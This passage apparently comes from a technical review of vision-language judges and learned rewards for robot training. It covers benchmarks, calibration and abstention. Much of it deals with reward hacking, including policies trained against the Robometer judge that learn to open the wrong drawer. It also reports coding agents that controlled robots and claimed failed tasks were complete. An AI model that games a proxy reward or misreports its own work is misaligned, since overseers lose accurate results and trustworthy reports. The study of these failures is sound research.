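The weakness also appears outside robotics. *reWordBench* (2025) found it in reward models for text, including some that score above 95 percent on standard tests, and reports that training for consistency made them more robust. *GridWM-Judge* describes the same sensitivity in vision-language models that judge simple grid worlds, and their verdicts also depend on the order of the evidence and the drawing style. The paper suggests that these models may not keep track of how actions change the scene.

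Stability alone doesn't show understanding, since a judge that ignored the instruction would be perfectly stable. A judge's score should also change when the instruction's meaning does. RRM-Bench-1K tests this with 322 comparisons in which a robot has finished only part of a task. An instruction that covers only the finished part should earn a higher score than the full instruction at the same moment. The general-purpose models, scoring whole videos, gave it a higher score in 68 to 90 percent of cases. The Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29 to 38 percent, VLAC-Cut in 39 percent and SOLE-R1 in 45 percent.

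Together, the two studies suggest that specialised judges may be stable under rewording partly because they depend less on the instruction and more on whether the video looks like a robot making progress. Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would need one set of judges and one set of videos, with some rewordings of the instruction that preserve its meaning and others that change a single condition, such as the colour of the cup.

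### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies usually change one thing at a time and use different judges, so they can't show whether an error comes from an incomplete instruction or from a judge that fails to use the instruction. A better experiment would start by having people write instructions for real robots, watch the attempts, and say whether they are satisfied and why. Their verdicts would be the standard for scoring the judges. The attempts would need to include enough wrong destinations, lost results, side effects and clumsy successes to measure each separately.

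Each judge would then assess the same attempts under several conditions. It would sometimes receive only the short instruction, in several wordings, and sometimes a full list of conditions that the person had approved before the robot moved. It would receive no examples, scored successes or the same number of scored failures, always from attempts outside the test. A second group of people would judge from the same videos as the model, with no access to the table. The competing explanations predict different results:

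| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The full list of conditions removes most errors | The short instruction left out too much |
| Errors remain with the full list, but scored failures remove them and scored successes don't | The judge lacked failure data |
| People who have only the video make the same errors | The video lacks the necessary evidence |
| Most errors fall on cases where the judge reports low confidence | The judge should ask or abstain in those cases |
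| Code written from the same list makes fewer errors than the judge | A learned judge is the wrong tool for these conditions |

More than one of these results could hold, and the answer will probably differ by type of failure. For instance, a full list might be enough to convey that a wrong destination counts as failure, while scored examples might be needed to convey that clumsy handling does.

The experiment should also include pairs of people who give the same instruction but want different things. For example, one person might want the cup on the plate quickly and be willing to wipe up any water, while the other would rather wait than have a spill. If the robot knocks over the glass, a judge that has only the instruction and the video can't agree with both. The judge would also need to know something about the person, either from their earlier verdicts or by asking them.

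## Whether judging skill carries over to new robots, tasks and camera views

A laboratory can usually train a judge that works on its own robot. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) found that a handful of recordings from the test environment were enough to train an early open model, but that the skill was hard to transfer to other environments. The model generalized better to new wording than to new scenes.

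A general judge has to do better than this, because its appeal is that nobody needs to label attempts for each new robot. Most published accuracy figures can't show whether it does, because each comes from a single collection of attempts, with one team's robots, cameras and definition of failure. A high score may be due as much to an easy collection as to a good judge.

### Fourteen collections, one question

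*FailBench* (September 2026) applies the same test to judges across many collections. Navasardyan and colleagues examined about 30 public collections and kept fourteen, twelve with real robots and two from simulators. They drew 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, and kept the original labels. They inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced those whose labels were wrong or unclear. About 75 percent of the failures are natural. The tasks range from moving items between bins to fitting parts on an assembly board.

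Thirteen models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Six were general vision-language models, two were trained for many kinds of robot work, and five were trained specifically to detect robot failures or grade attempts. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the thirteen collections that contain both successes and failures.

| Judge (September 2026) | Type | Average | Worst and best collection |
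|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58–0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning version | General | 0.69 | 0.49–0.90 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54–0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, reasoning version | General | 0.65 | 0.53–0.83 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.50–0.85 |
| RoboReward 8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.48–0.82 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49–0.75 |
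| ViFailback 8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50–0.83 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.43–0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, reasoning version | General | 0.53 | 0.46–0.58 |
| RoboFAC 7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50–0.55 |
| FailSense 3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.43–0.64 |

The best judge was wrong about one time in four. The last column shows that the same model can look nearly reliable on one collection and little better than guessing on another, so a score from a single collection means little. Whether a collection was simulated or real mattered less. The judges ranked in almost the same order on both kinds, and they scored only about one point higher on the simulated ones.

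All five failure detectors scored below every general model except the smallest. They also scored below their own base models, tested with the same prompt and settings. ViFailback lost 8.8 points, RoboReward 5.7 and RoboFAC 4.0, while Guardian and FailSense lost 0.3 or less, effectively a tie. RoboReward was trained to give grades from 1 to 5, so a yes-or-no test may understate its ability. The results still show no benefit from this kind of training on unfamiliar collections, and it seems to have hurt three of the detectors.

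### Why narrow training can make a judge worse

One explanation is that a judge learns to recognize how its developers made the failures. If they edited successful recordings, the edits may leave traces that real failures don't have. Guardian's developers supplied two of the fourteen collections. On the one with edited household recordings, Guardian scored 0.85 and its base model 0.56. On a bin-picking collection, where robots ran out of time in 61 of the 67 failures, Guardian scored 0.50 and its base model 0.73. Without the two collections from its developers, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

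Editing can't be the full explanation, because Guardian also beat its base model on its developers' other collection (0.74 to 0.58), where the failures are natural. Only these two collections in *FailBench* use pictures from the start and end of an attempt instead of video. Guardian was trained on such pictures, so some of its trouble on the other collections may come from the switch to video.

The collections also define failure differently. In one, a person steered the arm and made mistakes on purpose, and an attempt counts as a failure if any moment looks abnormal. In another, operators rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and a rating of 2 or higher counts as a success. A robot that drops the red cup, picks it up and puts it on the plate could fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A judge that has learned one team's rule will make errors under another, even if it sees correctly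 what the robot did.

Training can also teach a judge to favour one answer. ViFailback, like RoboFAC, was heavily biased towards answering "failure". This bias would be hard to detect on ViFailback's own test set, where 445 of the 500 attempts failed.

### RoboJev at home and away

Narrow training may also erase some of what the base model knew, which Chen (2026) tried to prevent in *RoboJev*. RoboJev starts from JEV-27B-VL, an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. It takes ten frames of an attempt, plus the last picture from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success without writing any reasoning. Chen trained it on 52,598 recordings and kept its image-processing part fixed.

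For each recording, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\text{CE}(y, q) + a\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

The first term measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from the correct answer $y$, with a weight $w$ that balances successes and failures. The second term, like the penalty in GRPO, penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities $q_0$. If the base model gives a 0.7 chance of success and the new model gives 0.9, this term is about 0.15. Chen set $a$ to 1 for most of the research collections and to 0 for the rest. The rest included the recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that was RoboJev's main test case.

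| Balanced accuracy in percent (October 2026) | RoboJev | Base model, same pictures | GPT-6.1 Sol, four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, all 268 attempts | 95.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SO-101 arm, 80 attempts at two new tasks | 92.5 | 91.3 | 96.3 |
| New laboratories and robots, 459 attempts | 78.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

RoboJev's AUROC fell from 0.993 on the SO-101 to 0.890 on the new laboratories and robots. The base model, without RoboJev's training, also fell, from 0.979 to 0.900, so most of the drop comes from the second set being harder for both models. The base model's lead on that set is small enough to be chance.

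The training helped mainly on familiar tasks. It added seven points over all the SO-101 attempts, but only about one point, or one attempt out of 80, on the two tasks missing from the robot training. Since the robot was the same, RoboJev seems to have learned more about how the familiar tasks end than about how this robot succeeds in general.

There is also some direct evidence of forgetting. A version of RoboJev without the second term in the loss had an AUROC of 0.847 on the new laboratories, compared with 0.890 with it, though Chen trained each version only once. For a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, Chen published scores with the change from training applied at partial strength:

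| Strength of the change | AUROC, SO-101 | AUROC, new laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.950 | 0.820 |
| 50% | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 75% | 0.979 | 0.773 |
| 100% | 0.978 | 0.750 |

After the halfway point, the small model stopped improving on the familiar robot and kept getting worse on the others. Developers who tested only on the familiar robot could therefore fail to notice that the model was losing general skill.

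Chen's comparison may also show some progress, since the models in *FailBench* are older than GPT-6.1 Sol. Both tests use SO-101 attempts from a collection called ArmnetBench. On the *FailBench* sample, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 4 scored 0.78. On Chen's sample, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 to 0.93 from only four pictures. But *FailBench* used only the most successful policy and aimed for an even split of successes and failures within each task, so a judge gains less there than on Chen's sample by recognising easy tasks or weak policies. On Chen's new laboratories and robots, the same three models scored only 0.74 to 0.79.

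### Longer reasoning and wrong verdicts

PRIMO R1's result on RoboFail raised the hope that learning to reason would produce a judge that transfers to new settings. Navasardyan and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning of Gemma 4, the strongest open model in their test. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful detail, but the model still judged the attempt a success. For a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. In another attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

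Gemini 3 Flash also had trouble recognising failures. In a set of 30 kitchen attempts that all failed, it labelled 12 as failures in the main run and 17 in a repeat.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort doesn't remove the bias towards success. Their figures support only the weaker claim that the errors didn't come from unusually short reasoning on hard cases. Confusing attempts probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing the effect of effort would require giving the same judge the same attempts with different limits on how much it can write.

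A rough comparison within the benchmark suggests a small benefit from reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 0.69 and the ordinary version 0.675, but their training also differs in other ways.

Stating the current stage of the task before giving a score doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. SOLE-R1 does this, and so does ProcVLM, which writes out the remaining steps first. In the November 2026 tests by Liang and colleagues, SOLE-R1 wrongly reported setbacks at 31 percent of the moments when the robot was advancing, and ProcVLM did so at 34 percent. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, which compared two neighbouring moments, was 8 percent. These models differ in size and training, so the stage descriptions may not be the cause of the false alarms.

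When a model reasons, and about what, may matter more than how much it writes. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, have a model settle the conditions for success before it receives any picture of the result:

1. The model reads the instruction and lists what must be true at the end.
2. It revises the list using a picture of the starting scene and one of the target object. If a cabinet door was already open, for example, the robot doesn't have to close it.
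3. An image generator draws a possible result, and the model uses the drawing to make the list more precise.
4. The model checks the list against 18 real pictures from the end of the attempt, without the drawing.

The test covered 6,500 attempts at 65 kinds of action in simulated kitchens. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people 86.1 percent of the time when it judged directly from the instruction and the final pictures. With the four steps, its agreement rose to 96.9 percent, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B reached 96.8 percent. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 95.4 percent of a sample.

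This is a strong result for a method that needs no training on the robot or its tasks. The gain doesn't come from reasoning alone, because the direct judge wasn't given the starting scene or the drawing. When the conditions were based only on the instruction, Qwen3-VL agreed with people just 82.5 percent of the time, partly because it invented requirements. The drawing helped only in writing the conditions. When the model also received it during the final check, agreement fell from 96.8 to 90.4 percent, probably because the model rejected valid results that looked different from the drawing. These results all come from one simulator, so the method's value on real robots is still unknown.

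### Motion is easier to judge than contact

After inspecting many errors by hand, Navasardyan and colleagues found no sign that the models' accuracy depended on the type of robot or task. It seemed to depend more on what the models had to see. They usually detected when a robot moved the wrong object, but usually missed when the gripper closed on nothing or its grip slipped.

The scores fit this reading. Gemma 4 scored 0.95 on a collection of staged mistakes, such as putting an object in the wrong position. On the assembly board, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated, no judge scored above 0.60 in the main run, and the average was 0.52. The assembly-board collection has only 124 attempts, so a score of 0.60 has a standard error of more than 0.04 and is barely distinguishable from guessing.

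The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody labelled all the attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. The assembly board is also unusual in other ways, and a model may not be able to recognise a correctly fitted part on it.

Cropping the picture should help when the decisive detail is small. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a box around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. They then cropped the pictures from fixed cameras to that box and asked for a verdict as before. Average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most where the scene was wide and the object small, with a gain of 11 points on one simulated collection, but the gain on the assembly board was only about two points.

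With Gemma 4 as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, but enlarging the cropped picture removed most of the gain. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, and it can't recover detail the camera didn't record.

Newer models have similar difficulties. The remaining errors in *PROVE* mostly concern whether an appliance had started or a door had fully closed. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a T-shirt 2 cm out of line is off by only about eight pixels in the main camera's picture.

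Bai and colleagues also found that models may overlook evidence they already have. They had two coding agents control robots. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 71 percent. A fresh judge, given the final pictures from 23 of the 30 tasks, recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model without the history of the attempt. The agents had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again, so a separate check at the end would probably catch many of them. Its usefulness would also depend on how often it rejected real successes.

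### When the camera misses the result

Some attempts can't be judged from a recording, however closely one watches. Chen had a person label 200 attempts from recordings that robot users had made public, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. A judge that has to answer yes or no can't report that an outcome is unclear. On the other 135, RoboJev was right 93 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94 percent.

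Liang and colleagues tested whether judging skill carries over to new camera views by changing only the camera. They labelled each view of an attempt by whether it showed enough to judge the task, then compared 347 videos with a poor view to videos of the same attempts with a good one. Of 26 judges, 24 were worse at telling progress from setbacks when the view was poor.

In another 22 videos, the task wasn't visible. When the general-purpose models compared neighbouring moments in these videos, six out of seven reported progress more than half the time, and one did so 99 percent of the time. None of the judges could report that it lacked evidence, partly because the comparison prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" and the specialised judges always return a score. When the general-purpose models scored whole videos, their scores stayed almost flat, which is sensible for a model that can't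 decline to answer. The test didn't measure how well the models would use an option to report missing evidence.

Extra cameras are one remedy. On 205 recordings with three synchronized views, GPT-6.1 Sol was better at telling progress from setbacks when it received all three together. It also did better than a majority vote of its verdicts on the separate views, so it was combining information across them. SOLE-R1 and the Robo-Dopamine judges did better with a poor main view plus other cameras than with a good view alone. But changing which camera counted as the main one changed some verdicts.

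Another remedy is to let the judge abstain. Fact-checking research suggests that offering this option isn't enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large language models answered questions even when the evidence was insufficient. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a system that checks claims about short videos, instead gathers evidence piece by piece and returns "insufficient" if it runs out before reaching a set threshold. A robot judge could similarly start by checking whether any view shows the bottom of the red cup.

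A stricter rule is to treat whatever the judge can't confirm as not done. Lyu and colleagues used this rule to label the training data for PROVE-Lite, a small, fast version of their judge. Under this rule, the judge is less likely to reward a failure it can't see, but it may also give no reward for a success hidden behind the robot's arm.

A judge that gives probabilities could abstain when its answer is close to 0.5, provided that its probabilities are accurate. To check RoboJev's, Chen sorted its predictions into ten groups by probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

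$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - s_b\right|$$

Here $\bar p_b$ is the average predicted probability in group $b$, $s_b$ is the share of its attempts that succeeded, and $n_b/N$ is the group's share of all attempts. The error was 0.032 on the SO-101 and 0.148 on the new laboratories and robots, where RoboJev often underestimated the chance of success. An attempt rated 0.5 may therefore be fairly likely to be a success on one robot but have only an even chance of being one on another. Chen recommends choosing the cut-off with labelled attempts from the new setting, so a laboratory that adopts a general judge would still need to label some attempts.

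## Whether a judge stays right when a robot is trained against it

A judge can be accurate on recordings and still fail as a reward, because training favours whatever the judge scores highly.

### When a proxy reward can be hacked

A judge's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward that people care about but can't compute. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when such a stand-in is safe. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

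$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no switch from one set of clean rooms to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

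That robot has only eight policies. If a policy may also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the result is much bleaker. Every proxy is then hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score. An invented judge for the red-cup task shows why getting the outcomes in the right order isn't enough:

| Outcome | True reward | Judge's score |
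|---|---|---|
| Cup on the plate | 1 | 1 |
| Cup held above the plate | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cup left on the table | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always hovers gets an average score of 0.8 from the judge, but its true average is 0.1. A policy that puts the cup on the plate half the time, and otherwise leaves it on the table, averages 0.5 on both. So although the judge ranks all three outcomes correctly, it gives a higher average score to the policy that never finishes the task.

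This result rests on a definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues describe as conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the policy the designers started with. If the true reward counts only whether the robot did its task, a proxy would not count as hackable for producing a robot that got better at the task but also broke more glasses.

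In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study what a judge's accuracy guarantees about a policy trained against it. They measure regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. They prove that a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are cases in which the policy can still turn out badly. The main reason is that a policy makes different attempts as it learns, so the test data no longer represent the attempts the judge has to assess. Suppose a judge errs on ten of a thousand test recordings, an error rate of 1 percent, and all ten show a hovering cup. If the policy learns to hover the cup, the judge will be wrong about every attempt.

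### Retraining the judge as the robot learns

If the robot moves away from the judge's training data, researchers can add its new attempts to the data. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, built a method around this idea called VICE. People supply examples of the finished task, and the method then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
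2. Train a classifier to tell the success examples from the policy's own states.
3. Improve the policy with a reward based on the classifier's output.

If the policy discovers that hovering fools the classifier, hovering appears among the negative examples in the next round and stops paying. Real successes end up among the negatives too, but they also match the success examples, so the classifier can't reject them with confidence. The mathematics makes this precise. For state $s$ and action $a$, the classifier's output $D$ and the reward $r$ are

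$$D = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad r = \log D - \log(1-D) = \log p(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $p$ is a learned estimate of how typical of success the state and action are, and $\pi$ is the probability that the policy chooses that action. The reward for an action falls when the policy chooses it more often than the success examples justify.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five simulated runs, so lower is better.

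| Task (2018) | Fixed classifier | VICE | True yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a spot 3 m away on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walking robot ended almost as far from its goal as it had started. Training with VICE even worked better than training with the true reward on two tasks, probably because VICE's scores also rewarded partial progress. However, the walking results with the true reward varied widely between runs.

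VICE needs success examples that include the robot's actions, which are awkward for a person to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) removed that requirement and had a person answer questions during training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, showed that reward models trained alongside one policy can fail when reused to train a new one from scratch. A continually corrected judge may therefore be right only about the policy it was corrected on. Robometer and RoboReward, by contrast, are each meant to be frozen and used with many robots.

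### The wrong drawer

Two checks usually persuade a laboratory to trust a frozen judge. It separates successes from failures, and robots get better at the task when they train on its scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a judge that passed both checks while the robot also learned to do the wrong thing more often. (They are not the team behind HIL-SERL.)

The researchers' simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at its task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In each training run it made 5,040 attempts, and the reward was either Robometer's probability of success in the last frame or the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers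 counted outcomes from the simulator's drawer positions, not from any judge's verdicts.

They then ran three policies from each kind of training on a real Franka arm, without training them further. The simulation figures below come from 512 fixed starting conditions per policy, and the real-arm figures come from 120 trials per row.

| Source of the reward (October 2026) | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
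|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure raised success by at least as much and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. All five Robometer runs showed the effect, as did three more in a repetition. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled. The two rewards differed there by 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

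The Robometer policy does its task more often than before, but in about half of the attempts where it now clearly achieves something, it achieves the wrong thing. A laboratory that tracked only success would have seen only the improvement. The looser definition of hacking doesn't count this as hacking yet either, because the robot's success rate has risen.

### Why a good AUROC hid the problem

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks healthy. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures. In most of the other 352 the robot achieved very little, and Robometer separated successes from those with an AUROC of 0.914:

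$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The easy failures make up 83 percent of the average, so a judge can score well overall even if it misjudges the rest. This holds for any test set in which most failures are obvious.

To find the source of Robometer's error, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. So Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task in the instruction, but very little on which drawer it named. RoboReward made the same error. This fits the RRM-Bench-1K results, in which judges detected dropped objects much more readily than wrong destinations.

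### How training shifts the outcomes

The researchers explain the drawer result with a rule from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximizes the average score but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the starting policy. If outcome $i$ has the old share $q_i$, the new share $p_i$ and the score $r_i$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

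The shares must add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each $p_i$ to zero, with a constant $\lambda$ for that condition, gives $r_i - \beta\log(p_i/q_i) - \beta - \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$p_i \propto q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Each outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times an exponential of its score. Here is the rule applied to the drawer policy's real starting shares, with invented scores and $\beta = 0.5$, on the simplifying assumption that all attempts with the same outcome score the same:

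| Outcome | Old share | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Old share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.172 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| Wrong drawer | 0.141 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.698 | 0.27 |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 0.40 |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both nearly double, replacing attempts that achieved little. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its score is above the average, which is about 0.39 in this example, so wrong-drawer failures can increase even if they score lower than successes. Robometer's actual average scores on the starting policy were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts.

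With heavy training, however, the highest scores decide the result. If the wrong drawer scored 0.9 instead of 0.8 and $\beta$ were 0.05, its share would grow to about 0.86, and success would fall from 0.17 to 0.14. Something similar happened in a simpler version of the experiment, which steered a fixed policy by choosing among 24 noise patterns, much as in the *RoboReward* robot trials. In two GRPO runs using Robometer's scores, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 in one and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

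Across 26 settings in these simpler experiments, the rule's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. When the whole policy trains, it can also learn new movements, which the rule does not account for. For the Robometer runs, the rule predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured rise averaged 10.2 points over all eight runs. With another reward, it predicted nearly twice the gain in success that training produced. The rule is safer to use for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

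### A prediction made before training

An explanation is better supported when it predicts new results than when it only fits known ones, so Luo and colleagues tested theirs on a second task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack takes the place of a right one. Under the rule, the scores of those two stacks should therefore be compared with each other rather than with the average over all attempts.

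Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and right ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. When the two cubes swapped places, the same reasoning implied no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to none. The prediction also held for a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys. The swap is the most persuasive evidence because only the positions of the two cubes changed, while the judge, robot and task stayed the same.

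This suggests a check that a laboratory can run before training. The laboratory records one set of attempts by the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the judge's average score for wrong-object failures with its average score for the attempts those failures would replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts. The prediction was right in all nine studies where the researchers tried the check, though they made two of the predictions after training. The check covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and that somebody has thought to label, so it would miss any new way of fooling the judge that the robot develops during training.

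### Putting the other objects back

Several simple remedies failed. Gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. A rule that withheld the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm excluded nearly all successful attempts, since 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Under this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

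In the remedy that worked, the simulator takes each finished attempt, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the frames, and passes them to the same Robometer with the same instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one, the new frames show it pulling at nothing. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed.

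Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69 percent, and success there rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the Robometer policies. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

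The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names, but no labels. It stops the judge from rewarding changes to unnamed objects, but also from penalizing them, so it would remove evidence that some people want the judge to have. In the red-cup task, for example, the redrawn pictures would show the glass standing upright after the robot had knocked it over.

Another remedy kept the original pictures and trained a small classifier on simulator outcomes, including attempts by policies that had trained against learned judges. When the classifier served as the reward on a second drawer layout, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score worked equally well, so Robometer added nothing measurable. Like VICE, the classifier learned from the kinds of failure that training produces, but it stayed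 fixed during the reported runs. It also requires someone to supply labels for the task, and avoiding that is the main attraction of a general judge.

### Rising reward without any success

The drawer policy improved, but a policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) never completed its task, which was to fit a nut onto a peg in simulation. Its judge, an unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B, often marked the task complete too early, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. The policy's reward kept rising as it trained on these judgments.

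Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge alone and rewrites the instruction. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on three to ten demonstrations, cut off at every possible moment. It keeps the wording with the highest value of

$$\text{share of unfinished clips judged correctly} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips judged correctly}$$

The weight of 0.01 means the system accepts many missed successes to avoid one false positive. On a can-moving task, the judge at first passed every finished clip and 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it passed 68.8 percent of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. Some of the winning instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives it that way next to the gripper.

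These percentages come from the same clips used to choose the wording, and every failure in those clips is a demonstration cut short, so they prove little about natural failures. The trained policies are better evidence. Success improved across the simulated tasks. In the only real task, which was putting a lid on a pot with a robot arm, training with the rewritten instruction worked about as well as training with a hand-written success test, though there were only three training runs.

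### Why false positives cost more

Demo2Reward's lopsided weighting is consistent with an earlier result. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in video games and grid worlds with rewards from image-text models, which scored how well the agent's behaviour matched an instruction. These agents did worse than agents that received a bonus just for exploring. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the models sometimes rewarded the agent for falling off a cliff.

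The researchers compared the two kinds of error directly by damaging a perfect judge in two ways. One version failed to reward some of the real subgoals. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small bonus of 0.1, once each, at other places on the map. The false bonuses lowered final performance more than the missing rewards did. An agent that misses a reward may get it on another try, but a false reward gives it a reason to go somewhere useless. Huang and colleagues also show mathematically that overestimating how close an agent is to its goal loosens the guarantee on its final performance, while underestimating it does not.

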